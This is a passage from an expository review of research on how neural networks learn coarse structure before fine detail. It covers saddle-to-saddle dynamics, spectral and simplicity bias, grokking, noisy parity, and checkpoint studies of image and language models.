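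Some detail is too faint for the network to learn, however long it trains on the same data. Saxe and colleagues analysed categories hidden among random properties and found a threshold below which the network never learns to pick out a category. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, a category of 40 items sharing 40 properties is above the threshold, but one of 30 items sharing 30 properties is below it.

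### From saddle to saddle

A saddle is a point where the gradient of the loss is zero but some directions lead downhill. A deep linear network has a saddle where all its weights are zero, so training from small weights starts near it. Training stays slow until one pattern has grown enough to move the weights away from the saddle, and then often slows again near another.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends this account to convolutional networks, ReLU networks and attention, the mechanism by which language models combine information from different words. The argument uses two facts. First, one can copy the best solution of a narrow network into a wider one, for example by giving the extra units zero weights. The gradient there is still zero, but the wider network usually has a direction that reduces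 the error, which the narrow one lacked. Second, units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical, and a wide network can behave like a narrow one for a long time. Training from small weights approaches the best solution available with one effective unit, pauses, escapes by bringing in another unit, and repeats.

Simple here means expressible with few units. In a linear network, this means low rank (few independent patterns). In a ReLU network, it means few kinks, and in an attention model, few attention heads, each of which looks up information in its own way.

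Learning separates into stages for different reasons in different networks. In linear networks, the separation comes from the data, because strong patterns grow faster. In the simplified attention models that Zhang and colleagues analysed, it comes from the random starting weights, because each head grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its size. If two heads follow dv/dt = v² and start at 0.01 and 0.009, the second is still at about 0.08 when the first reaches 1.

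Simulations confirmed the difference. Making all the patterns equally strong removed every plateau after the first in linear networks, but only shortened the plateaus in attention models. Adding heads also shortened the plateaus in attention models, while widening a linear network had little effect.

Large random starting weights remove the stages, and intermediate ones blur them, though the network still learns solutions of roughly increasing complexity. Tanh networks probably do not follow the saddle-to-saddle path in general. Zhang and colleagues' results on saddles cover deep networks, but they analyse how training moves between saddles only in two-layer networks.

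### Deeper networks and attention

For deep ReLU networks, theorists have proved results only about the first escape, from the saddle at zero. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2025) studies the direction in which a network leaves this saddle fastest. In that direction, the later layers are close to rank one, so they pass on little more than a single pattern, while the first layers can carry several. The bias is mild, because the guaranteed dominance of the leading pattern grows only as the fourth root of the layer's position and is just twice as strong at layer 16 as at layer 1. Training may not find this fastest direction, and the later saddles are still a conjecture.

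In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) calculated how long the first plateau lasts in deep networks with smooth units. If r layers start with weights of size ε and r is at least 3, the plateau's length scales as ε to the power −(r − 2). With four such layers, making the weights ten times smaller makes the plateau a hundred times longer. When their single-output networks learned a target with several features, all the features began to grow together, in fixed proportions, instead of one at a time. Many value functions also have a single output, so the stages seen in a network that predicts dozens of properties may not occur in them.

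Attention models do learn in stages when some information matters more than the rest. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict a symbol from three groups of earlier symbols, some of which influenced it more than others. At first, all three attention heads attended to the most influential group. One head then moved to the second group, and later another moved to the third. When the groups had equal influence, the model learned one first and then the other two together. Yüksel and colleagues also proved that learning proceeds in stages on a simplified regression task, assuming that the heads start out nearly identical and the data are unlimited.

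An attention model can partly unlearn what it learned first, even when its training objective stays the same. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a one-layer transformer in *Focus and Dilution*, using sequences with one common symbol and many rare ones. The model's attention first concentrated on the common symbol. This focus weakened as its internal representation of the symbols adapted, and small differences among the rare symbols then started a new cycle. The mathematics requires small starting weights and a very simple source of data, but Chen and colleagues saw similar cycles on Wikipedia text and children's stories.

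The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can remove this order. Muon, which DeepSeek used for its V4 model, rescales each update so that strong and weak directions move the weights equally far. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) describes how a simplified version behaves in deep linear networks. All patterns grow at the same speed, so the weak ones finish first. A pattern of strength 4 takes twice as long to learn as one of strength 1, whereas under ordinary gradient descent it takes about a quarter of the time.

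In one of their experiments, losing the order hurt generalisation. Seven input formats and seven output formats shared a hidden layer, and training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. Gradient descent found the common structure and handled the other 35 combinations correctly. Simplified Muon fitted the 14 equally well but memorised each one separately.

It may be hard for a person to judge which features are coarse. In another experiment, Dragutinović and colleagues added one pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a position that identified the digit. The pixel looks like the simpler cue, but a network trained by gradient descent relied mainly on the digit's shape for much of training when the pixel was faint, and turned to the pixel when it was bright.

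### Theories of where training ends

Another family of theories explains why trained networks tend to be simple without tracking how they change during training. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) starts from the parameter-function map, which maps each setting of the weights to the function the network computes. Many settings give the same function. If simple functions have far more settings than complex ones, even weights drawn at random will usually give a simple function.

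*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports such draws for functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 2¹²⁸ of these functions, about 3 × 10³⁸, so a uniform draw would almost never produce any particular one. In 100 million random settings of a ten-layer network, simple functions came up vastly more often than they would under a uniform draw. A function counted as simpler the more the list of its outputs could be compressed. When the weights have a large spread, the preference weakens and most draws are complex, because complex functions are so numerous.

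Training seems to produce similar functions to random sampling, though it is a different process. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compares how often stochastic gradient descent (gradient descent on small random batches of data) arrives at a function with how often random sampling would pick it from the functions that fit the training data. The two frequencies correlate closely across a range of networks and datasets.

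Neither frequency measures when a network learns a pattern. This kind of random sampling considers only networks that already fit the data, so it cannot show what they computed earlier. The final function does not determine the order of learning, since a one-layer and a two-layer linear network can end with exactly the same function even though the first learns its patterns together and the second learns them one at a time.

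A simple function can also be very hard to find, so simplicity alone does not guarantee that a network will learn a function early. The parity of k inputs, each +1 or −1, is their product, and a network needs only about k units to compute it. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, asked how varied a two-layer network's units must be at the start for noisy gradients to reveal which k of D inputs matter. For a given level of noise, the required variety grows at least as fast as D to the power k − 2. With k = 4, doubling the number of inputs at least quadruples the required variety.

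The compression account of Marty and colleagues is also about endpoints. In their formula, the learner minimises

length of the rule + N × extra bits per example,

where N is the number of training examples and the extra bits measure how much worse the rule predicts than the best possible one. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and costs 0.5 extra bits per example, the intended rule takes 1,000 bits and costs 0.1, and a rule that also exploits quirks of the training environment takes 10,000 bits and costs nothing extra. The shortcut wins up to 2,250 examples, the intended rule from there to 90,000, and the most complex rule after that. Marty and colleagues tested the idea on images of digits that carried an unreliable colour and a complicated watermark, and trained networks moved between features much as the theory predicted.

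N is the number of training examples, not training steps. A network that makes 100 passes over 2,000 examples still has N = 2,000, and the theory predicts the shortcut however long training continues. In practice, though, training time and the amount of data interact. When Yüksel and colleagues reduced the training set, their transformers completed fewer stages before they began to overfit, so less data left a simpler model. This effect comes from the dynamics of training and does not follow from the compression formula alone.

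### What learned features change for a staged target

With fixed features, a coarse first stage only delayed the fine detail. The same happens in deep linear networks if the patterns are independent. If the first target contains only the pattern of strength 4, the weak pattern stays at about 0.001 until the second stage starts, and then begins to grow slowly.

The result changes when both stages use the same internal distinction. Suppose the first stage has taught the hidden layer to separate animals from plants, leaving a = 1, and the second trains a new property that depends on that separation, with strength 1 and output weights starting at b = 0. The equations then give a half-way time of 0.60τ, compared with 3.45τ from scratch, because the network already has the feature and skips the plateau. In 2013, Saxe and colleagues showed a related benefit of training first on the inputs alone,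 which speeds up later learning if the structure of the inputs matches the task.

Non-linear targets can benefit more. *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* defines the leap of a target as, roughly, the largest number of new inputs that the network must discover at once. The target x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3, but x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of only 1, because each term adds one input to those before it. The paper conjectures that learning time grows as d to the power of the leap or 2, whichever is larger, where d is the number of inputs, and proves a version for certain two-layer networks. With d = 100, the simpler terms would make learning about 100 times faster. An early reward might supply simpler terms when the final reward lacks them, but it would have to use the same inputs as the final task, not just be broad.

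Mistakes also last longer. If the first stage teaches a false pattern of strength 4 and the second stage sets its target to zero, the equation becomes τ du/dt = −2u². The network takes 1.6τ to learn 99% of the pattern and 12.4τ to remove 99% of it. Most of the pattern disappears quickly, but removal slows as u shrinks, whereas in the kernel regime the error shrinks at a constant proportional rate. If a later reward favoured the pattern again, the network would start from the remaining 1% and relearn half of the pattern in 0.57τ, rather than the 1.04τ it took the first time.

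How widely a network applies something new also depends on when in training the designer introduces it. Saxe and colleagues (2018) calculated what happens when a network learns a new fact about one item, such as that a pine has property x, by changing only its output weights. The network extends the fact to items that it represents similarly. Early in training it represents all items similarly, so it applies the fact to many of them, while later it applies the fact only to close relatives of the pine. By this reasoning, rewarding a behaviour early would spread it across many situations, and giving the same reward late would produce a narrower habit.

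Perfecting the coarse stage before moving on could also leave the network with less varied features to build on. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, proved that small starting weights make a two-layer network's features cluster around a few directions early in training, however many units it has. On one family of datasets, the features became even less varied as the loss approached zero. They therefore suggested that features from the middle of training transfer better to new tasks, and experiments on pairs of images supported the idea.

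The first stage of training can affect a network's internal features even when it doesn't affect the final outputs. Saxe and colleagues compared linear networks that learned the same task from different random weights. The similarities between items in the hidden layer ended up nearly the same across networks when the initial weights were small, but differed when they were large, even though the networks' outputs agreed. A network entering a second stage no longer has small weights, so it may keep an arrangement that suited the first stage. That could explain the misshapen sphere in the small network that began with six colours.

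## Controlled experiments on the order of learning

Theories of learning order cover simplified networks, so researchers have also measured the order directly. They usually build a task with known simple and complex parts and record when a network learns each one. The network usually learns something simple first, but "simple" means something different in almost every experiment.

### Waves and false labels

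Rahaman and colleagues trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units on a target made of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, 15, ..., 50, sampled at 200 evenly spaced points. During training, they regularly took the Fourier transform of the network's output to measure how much of each wave it had reproduced. Simple here means low-frequency, and the network learned the lower-frequency waves first, whatever their amplitudes. The layers' weights grew as it learned the higher-frequency waves, which fits the argument that a network can't learn high frequencies until its weights have grown.

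They also tested how fragile each part of the finished function was. After training a network on waves of frequency 10 to 50, they shifted all its weights by a fixed amount in a random direction and averaged the effect over 100 directions. The high-frequency waves faded at much smaller shifts than the low-frequency ones, so fine detail seems to need more exact weights. The apparent sturdiness of the coarse form gives only limited support to the sculpting picture, because a new reward does not shift the weights at random. It moves them in the direction that reduces the new error fastest, and in the kernel regime the coarse modes respond fastest to such moves. The test also examined only a finished network, so it is not evidence about the order of learning.

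Rahaman and colleagues tested handwritten digits by adding a wave of known frequency to the correct outputs, because taking the Fourier transform of a function of 784 pixels is impractical. They then measured the network's error against the clean outputs. The network fitted a low-frequency wave along with the digits, and a taller wave raised the error more. With a high-frequency wave, the error fell early in training as the network learned the digits, then rose as it learned the wave. The lowest error hardly depended on the height of the high-frequency wave. The network therefore learned coarse structure before fine detail on real images too, although the fine detail in this test was artificial. The experiment does not show whether a network also learns the naturally subtle differences between digits late.

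Random labels are another kind of artificial detail, one with no pattern. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In some runs they replaced the labels with random ones, and in others they replaced the images with random noise. In one test, they trained 100 networks for a single epoch from different starting weights and counted how often the networks misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, nearly all the networks got certain examples right and certain others wrong. With noise in place of the images, error rates varied between examples about as much as they would by chance. Real data contain easy examples, apparently because many images share a pattern that a network finds in its first epoch.

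Arpit and colleagues measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, the share of images whose predicted class can be changed by altering pixel values by at most 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 255. A high ratio means boundaries between classes run close to many images. The ratio rose during training and ended higher for networks trained on noise. When between 20% and 80% of the labels were random, accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as the ratio climbed. Basri and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in accuracy with half of the labels random. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, slowed the memorising of random labels with little loss of performance on real data.

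Real patterns are simpler than random labels, but they are also shared by many examples. A gradient step on one picture of a seven also helps with other sevens, while a step on a mislabelled picture helps only with that picture. Networks might learn the real pattern early because it is simple or because thousands of examples reinforce it, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) notes that Arpit and colleagues did not rigorously explain the effect, and points to deep linear networks, which learn strong patterns first and therefore memorise the noisy modes late. If repetition is the cause, a designer could make a network learn even an intricate behaviour early by rewarding it often.

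The late, memorised detail also varies from one network to another. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks which perfectly memorise the same random labels make substantially different predictions on new images. Similarly, in Rahaman and colleagues' experiment with flower-shaped data, two networks that differed only in their starting weights classified a wave of frequency 200 almost perfectly along a curve with 20 petals, but their predictions differed over much of the surrounding plane. A late reward that a network satisfies by memorising may therefore leave its behaviour on other inputs to chance.

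### How much a straight-line rule explains

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, asked how much of a network's early success a linear classifier can account for. Such a classifier adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold, so its boundary is a straight line or a flat surface. They defined the explained part of the success as

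μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L),

where F is the network's prediction, Y the true label and L the linear classifier's prediction. I(F; Y) is the information that the network's prediction gives about the label. I(F; Y | L) is the information it still gives once L is known. If the network gets its successes from the same rule as the linear classifier, the second term is zero and μ equals the network's whole success.

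Nakkiran and colleagues applied this to four two-way classification tasks, including telling the digits 0–4 from 5–9 and photographs of animals from photographs of objects. When a network first matched the linear classifier's performance, the linear rule explained between 74% and 80% of the network's success. For comparison, a classifier that was equally accurate but made its errors at random explained between 2% and 52%. The gap was smallest on the digits, at 79% against 52%, because two accurate classifiers agree on most examples whatever rules they use.

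They then measured simplicity by the number of layers, comparing an 18-layer network with networks of two, four and six layers. The smaller networks explained 68%, 72% and 72% of the large network's success at the corresponding points in its training, while equally accurate random classifiers explained 20%, 31% and 40%. The stages were less distinct than with the linear rule.

A network can match a linear rule on the data without being linear. In one demonstration, the network's answers on the data matched a straight line, but its boundary was very jagged away from the data. The choice of rule could also favour the result, because in the hardest task, where many linear rules performed about equally well, Nakkiran and colleagues picked the one that best matched the network.

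The amount of success that the linear part explained levelled off and did not shrink noticeably, even after the networks had fitted every training example. This can be consistent with the finding by Belrose and colleagues that networks lose their early ability to classify artificial images that keep only simple statistics, because a network's answers on real images can keep agreeing with a linear rule after the network has stopped relying on the statistics behind that rule. The training objective never changed, so it rewarded the linear part throughout, and the result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a designer changes the reward.

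Whether a network keeps the simple rule may also depend on how it first learned it. In a small demonstration, Nakkiran and colleagues took points that a straight line separates, gave 10% of them wrong labels, and prepared two networks that were each 88% accurate on this training set. One had taken 100 steps of ordinary training. The other had learned the same points mixed with extra points that had random labels. Both then continued training on the original points alone. The first fitted the wrong labels without losing accuracy on new points. The second also fitted its training set better but did not improve on new points.

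### Copies of the data with detail removed

A network can learn to use increasingly complex statistics of its data even if its function never becomes more complex. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) demonstrates this with a single unit that separates two rectangular clouds of points. The unit's boundary is always a straight line, but its angle changes in stages. The angle depends at first only on the average position of each class, then also on how each class spreads out, and finally on higher-order statistics that describe the rectangles' shape. At that last stage, the unit makes no errors.

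They trained deep networks on artificial copies of CIFAR10 and scored them on the real photographs. Belrose and colleagues did the reverse, training on real images and scoring on artificial ones. If a network trained on a copy scores as well as one trained on the real images, the details missing from the copy have not yet affected the score. For ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, the two scores stayed about equal for the following lengths of training.

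| Copy of the training images | What it keeps | Scores match for about |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples fitted to each class | Means and covariances | 50 steps |
| Images from generative adversarial networks | The same, plus some higher-order structure | 1,000 steps |
| Images from a diffusion model | More of the higher-order structure | 2,000 steps |

The samples in the top row look like coloured fog. Each step used 128 images, so the network saw about 6,400 images, roughly an eighth of one pass through the training set, before real photographs gave it any advantage over these samples.

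Refinetti and colleagues also found this order when they took a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet and retrained all of its weights on CIFAR10, a much smaller set of photographs. The network learned faster than one starting from random weights, but it still used the simple statistics first. In staged training, every stage after the first also starts from a trained network, so coarse-first learning may begin again with each new task, instead of happening once at the start and leaving only detail for later.

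Beyond the covariances, the copies cannot isolate one level of statistics at a time, because no distribution can have chosen third-order statistics and none of higher order. The lower rows of the table therefore compare image generators of different quality. Two networks with equal accuracy may also get different images right. Refinetti and colleagues tested photographs from only one collection and left larger collections and language to later work. They trained each network on one copy throughout, so the experiment does not show what would happen to a network that switched from the fog images to the photographs partway through training.

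### When the detail never comes

In all these experiments, learning the simple part of the task left errors that only the complex part could remove. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made a simple and a complex feature predict the label equally well, so the network no longer needed the complex feature to remove errors. They measured a feature's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to classify the data perfectly from that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece, and a "5-slab" feature, whose five bands alternate between the classes, needs four.

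Their main artificial dataset had one linear feature and 49 5-slab features, each of which was enough on its own to classify every example. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its link with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the 5-slab features together changed neither its accuracy nor its confidence in each answer. The result was the same with 249 complex features and one simple one.

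The same result held for images. Shah and colleagues joined each photograph of a car to a handwritten 0 and each photograph of a truck to a handwritten 1. Four standard image networks classified the pairs perfectly using the digits alone. The networks could learn the harder features when the simpler ones were removed. Without the digits, one of the four told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy, and networks trained without the linear feature learned the 5-slab features perfectly.

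The loss function causes this. With cross-entropy, an example changes the weights in proportion to the probability the network assigns to the wrong answer. When that probability has fallen from 50% to 1%, the example changes the weights on every feature, including the unused ones, only a fiftieth as much. Shah and colleagues proved a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer and the hinge loss, which is zero once an example is classified correctly by a sufficient margin. In that network, training increases the weights on the linear feature and leaves those on a 3-slab feature close to their random starting values.

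A coarse solution that satisfies the objective can therefore stop refinement altogether. Suppose a first reward teaches a network a crude rule, and a second reward is meant to teach a subtler one, but the two rules agree in every situation that arises in training. The crude rule already earns the full second reward, so the network has nothing more to learn from it. The second stage can cause refinement only if it includes situations in which the crude rule loses reward.

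Even then, the network may not refine its rule. In another experiment, the linear feature could classify only 95% of examples correctly, while each of the 7-slab features could classify all of them. The networks still relied on the linear feature. They scored between 94% and 95% on new data but between 98% and 99.9% on the training set, so they must have memorised most of the exceptions instead of using the better features. Changing the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay (which steadily pulls all weights towards zero) did not help. Neither combining several networks nor training on deliberately altered inputs made networks use the complex features in Shah and colleagues' data.

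These datasets are extreme because each feature is either perfectly clean or slightly noisy, the features are separate, and the gap in simplicity is wide. Shah and colleagues say that their search of training settings does not prove that ordinary gradient descent must fail. They conjecture that the same effect explains why networks trained on natural data rely on image backgrounds and other unintended cues.

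### Memorising before finding the rule

Sometimes a network memorises its training examples first and learns the general rule long afterwards. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered this in *Grokking*, using small artificial tasks such as clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2. In some runs, accuracy on sums the network had not seen stayed no better than guessing until well after it had fitted its training set, and then rose to 100%. The smaller the training set, the more training this took.

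If "simple" means "has a short description", grokking reverses the usual order, because the network memorises the training answers before it learns the simpler rule. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) argues that the complexity of memorising grows with the number of training examples, while that of the rule stays constant. With enough data the rule is therefore simpler, but it is harder to reach by small steps. Once the network has learned most of the rule, training removes the memorised answers in what the paper calls a cleanup phase. Here later learning replaces earlier learning instead of refining it, even though the designer has changed nothing.

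*Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) attributes the delay in grokking to the size of the weights. As overall weight size increases, training loss falls and then stays low, forming an L-shaped curve, while loss on new data is low only at intermediate sizes, forming a U. A network with very large weights can therefore fit its training data at once but do badly on new examples until weight decay slowly shrinks the weights to an intermediate size. Using this explanation, Liu and colleagues produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on artificial tasks. Grokking can therefore occur outside arithmetic and is not inevitable within it. The role of weight size fits the theoretical result that large starting weights remove the stages seen in networks that start with small weights.

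A designer who judged such a network by its training score would think it had finished learning when it had not yet learned the intended rule. Stopping early protects against fitting random labels, but here it would leave a network that had memorised the answers without learning the rule.

### Inputs and units that favour fine detail

The preference for low frequencies can disappear after a change to the inputs. Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, worked with networks that store a picture by taking the position of a pixel and returning its colour. An ordinary network of this kind gives a blurry picture. They replaced each position v with a list of waves,

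a₁cos(2πb₁·v), a₁sin(2πb₁·v), …, aₘcos(2πbₘ·v), aₘsin(2πbₘ·v),

where the numbers b set the frequencies and the numbers a set their strengths. The picture became sharp.

The list changes which inputs look similar to the network. The product of the lists for two positions is

a₁²cos(2πb₁·(v₁ − v₂)) + … + aₘ²cos(2πbₘ·(v₁ − v₂)),

so it depends only on the distance and direction between them. If the list contains only slow waves, the product stays large over long distances, and a gradient step at one pixel moves the colours of a wide area together. Fast waves make it fall off quickly. Each step then changes only the nearest pixels, and neighbouring pixels no longer hold each other back. In the terms of the kernel theory, the eigenvalues of the high frequencies rise.

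Tancik and colleagues measured the effect with a four-layer network and 32 training points on a wavy line. They encoded each input as a set of waves and gave the wave of frequency j the strength 1/jᵖ, so lowering p strengthened the fast waves. With only the slowest wave, the network practically never learned the high frequencies. With stronger fast waves it learned all of them, and the training error fell faster as p was lowered. Accuracy between the training points was best at p = 1 and got worse below that, as the network began to overfit. The preference for low frequencies is therefore adjustable, but removing too much of it reduces accuracy on new data. Reinforcement-learning researchers have made similar changes to value functions.

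The bias also depends on the network's units. Networks built from triangular "hat" units showed no spectral bias in the experiments mentioned earlier, and Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, cites work by Teney and colleagues, who designed units that make a network favour complex functions. Smaller changes to the units have smaller effects. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* tested CLIP models, which match images to text, by changing one band of detail in an image at a time and measuring how much the output moved for a change of a given size. After further training on CIFAR10, a 101-layer model was more sensitive to the finest detail (7.45) than to the coarsest (4.24). Replacing its ReLU units with much smoother ones reversed the order, with scores of 3.00 for the finest detail and 4.03 for the coarsest. A 50-layer model favoured coarse detail even with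 ordinary units.

Results like the first one suggest that a network can use fine texture as a shortcut, which is compatible with spectral bias. Spectral bias concerns how quickly the network's output changes as the whole image changes, whereas the frequency of an image describes how quickly brightness changes from pixel to pixel. A network that adds up the brightness of alternate pixels and subtracts the rest responds only to the finest texture, yet its output is a linear function of the image, and linear functions are among the simplest. If such a texture separates the classes, a network may well learn it early, even though a person would call it fine detail. The CLIP experiments measured networks after training, so they do not show when the sensitivity to texture arose.

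### Tasks with no coarse part

Some tasks have no simple structure to learn first. Paren compared two kinds of network on one such task, noisy parity. Each input is a string of d bits, about half of which are relevant, and the answer depends on whether the number of ones among the relevant bits is odd or even. Knowing all but one of the relevant bits gives no hint of the answer. With 16 bits there are 12,870 possible sets of eight relevant bits, and with 22 bits there are 705,432 possible sets of eleven. Paren measured complexity by the number of bits and added noise by mislabelling a fixed share of the examples.

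The networks were small transformers and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. After 10,000 training steps, MLPs had reliably learned 16-bit parity from 8,000 examples and 22-bit parity from 80,000. More data did not help the transformers in the same way, as their results on 18-bit parity show.

| Training examples | Training steps | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data |
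|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 10,000 | 99.3% | 53.7% |
| 8,000 | 10,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% |
| 80,000 | 10,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% |
| 80,000 | 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

With few examples, the transformer memorised them. With many, it had learned neither the examples nor the rule after 10,000 steps, but it learned the rule perfectly when given 100,000. Paren suggests that varied data make the useful part of each gradient harder to distinguish from noise, but did not test this. Training on a tenth of the examples for most of the run and then on all of them also helped, though this schedule starts with less data rather than a coarser version of the task.

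Transformers were more robust than MLPs to wrong answers in the training data but performed worse on long strings. Paren attributes both differences to the transformer's stronger simplicity bias. This bias keeps the network from memorising errors, but it can also keep it from learning anything useful when the only useful rule is complex.

Paren also combined several parities in one dataset. Five were short and gave the right answer 60% of the time, while a sixth could be longer and was always right. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network fitted the training data almost perfectly, but they struggled to use the reliable parity once it reached 10 bits. When the unreliable parities had only two bits each, the networks managed until the reliable one reached 14 bits. This agrees with Shah and colleagues' finding that networks memorise exceptions instead of adopting a better but more complex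 feature. But in a dataset with just two parities, one of them 8 bits long and right 85% of the time, both kinds of network learned to use the better one in every case once they had at least 80,000 examples. One likely reason is that a larger training set makes the exceptions harder to memorise.

Paren did not design the study to compare the two kinds of network directly. The transformers had about 35 times as many weights, a lower learning rate and extra measures against overfitting. All the networks were small and used variants of the Adam optimiser. Natural tasks usually contain partial clues that parity lacks. The study is better evidence that the order can fail, and that the type of network affects how it fails, than evidence of how often it fails in practice.

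### Conditions for the usual order

Whether a network learns coarse structure before fine detail depends on the task, the network and the training procedure. The task must have a coarse part that the network can detect separately from the rest, such as slow waves or class averages. The relevant bits of a parity don't meet this condition, because the network can't detect them individually. It helps if many examples share the coarse part. The network's input encoding and units must also make it respond similarly to inputs that differ little in relevant ways, which Fourier features and hat units can prevent. Its initial weights must be small enough that it can't memorise the training set before it finds any common pattern.

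After learning the coarse structure, a network learns the finer detail only under certain conditions. The coarse solution must leave errors that the complex feature can reduce, and memorising the exceptions must not be easier than learning that feature. The data must contain enough cases where the coarse solution fails, and training must last long enough for the network to find the better rule.

With staged rewards, the conditions for learning fine detail are harder to meet than those for learning coarse structure. A broad early reward will often have a coarse part, since designers choose it for that reason. But the better the first stage works, the fewer errors remain to drive learning in the second, and a system that has learned to act well in common situations may seldom encounter the situations that would show where its rule is too crude.

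## Training records of large image, language and protein models

Most of the experiments described above used small networks or artificial targets. To see whether realistic models learn in the same order, researchers test checkpoints, which are copies of a network's weights that developers save at intervals during training. These tests show what the network had learned by each point.

### Image classifiers

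Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, used two indirect measures of frequency in image classifiers. The first extends to ten classes the method that Rahaman and colleagues used on handwritten digits, adding a wave of known frequency to the correct outputs. For each training image x, they calculated

S(x) = α(1 + sin(2πf(‖x‖ − m))),

where ‖x‖ is the length of the image as a vector of pixel values, m is the average length, f is the wave's frequency and α sets its height. They took a share S(x) of the probability away from the correct class and spread it evenly over all ten classes. A network that has learned the wave predicts these distorted labels on new images better than one that has learned only the classes. The difference between its losses on the true and distorted labels therefore indicates how well it has learned the wave.

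Fridovich-Keil and colleagues trained six networks on CIFAR10 for 250 epochs. The networks fitted the lowest-frequency waves almost immediately and never fitted the highest-frequency ones. Within two families of networks, wider versions learned a wave of frequency 0.039 more readily than narrower ones. The team concluded that larger models learn high frequencies faster, but the evidence about speed is indirect because they compared the lowest value the difference in losses reached, not the time taken to reach it. Stronger weight decay delayed the learning of high frequencies, as one would expect if networks need large weights to produce them.

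The second measure does not change the labels. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues blended one photograph into another in small steps and recorded how abruptly the network's predictions changed. As training continued, the changes became more abrupt between photographs of different classes but smoother between photographs of the same class. Training therefore removed detail within each class as well as adding fine detail to a coarse function. The difference between the two kinds of blend also grew in ten networks trained on ImageNet, although in some of them the changes within a class became more abrupt too. Blended images look unlike natural photographs, so the measure may not reflect how the networks treat real ones.

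*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* examines which statistics of the images a network uses. Belrose and colleagues tested networks on images that keep only low-order statistics, and on images from one class edited to have the statistics of another. For example, they edited a set of bird photographs to have the same averages and covariances as a set of truck photographs, changing each photograph as little as possible. A network that relies on those statistics should classify the edited birds as trucks.

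The networks trained on CIFAR10 for 65,536 steps. When images from one class were altered to match only another class's distribution of values at each pixel, networks tended to label them as the new class between about steps 16 and 4,096, most strongly at step 512. When images were instead given the new class's averages and covariances, one type of network, ConvNeXt, labelled more than 40% of them as the new class at step 1,024, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Network size had very little effect on these curves.

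The results depended on the dataset. On photographs of house numbers, no network ever did better than chance on images that kept only first-order statistics, probably because the digits vary so much in colour, font and background. On handwritten digits, networks lost little of their early ability to classify the artificial images. Averages and covariances are enough to produce recognisable digits, so a network that has learned finer detail can still classify them.

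### Language models

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Belrose and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The research group EleutherAI had published checkpoints of these models from throughout training. Belrose and colleagues generated two kinds of random text, one that matched only the training data's token frequencies and one that also matched its frequencies of token pairs.

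The models' loss on both kinds of text first fell as they learned these frequencies, then rose, probably because they had begun to predict longer patterns that random text lacks. Later it fell again, apparently for a different reason. At late checkpoints of the largest model, predictions improved from the beginning of each random text to its end, which suggests that the model was inferring the statistics from the text itself. In smaller models, the loss rose again towards the end of training. A model can therefore do well on simple statistics at two points in training, using a different ability each time, and its average loss alone doesn't show which one it is using.

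*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tested 1,418 checkpoints on about 78,000 words in sentences not in the training data. It compared the probability each model gave a word with estimates based on the word's frequency and on the frequencies of sequences of two to five words. The match with single-word frequencies peaked first, followed by the matches with progressively longer sequences. As the match with longer sequences improved, the match with shorter ones worsened, especially in larger models. The coarse preference weakened but persisted. Even late in training, the models gave common words more probability than the five-word frequencies justified.

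The same order appeared in transformers and in two other designs, Mamba and RWKV. When Michaelov and colleagues trained small models of all three designs on the same text, the models' predictions correlated at 0.93 or more from step 80 onwards. Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Pythia models generally passed through the phases in fewer steps than smaller ones, but the smaller of two sizes of GPT-2, an older transformer, was faster than the larger. The finding that larger image classifiers learn fine structure faster may therefore not hold for language models.

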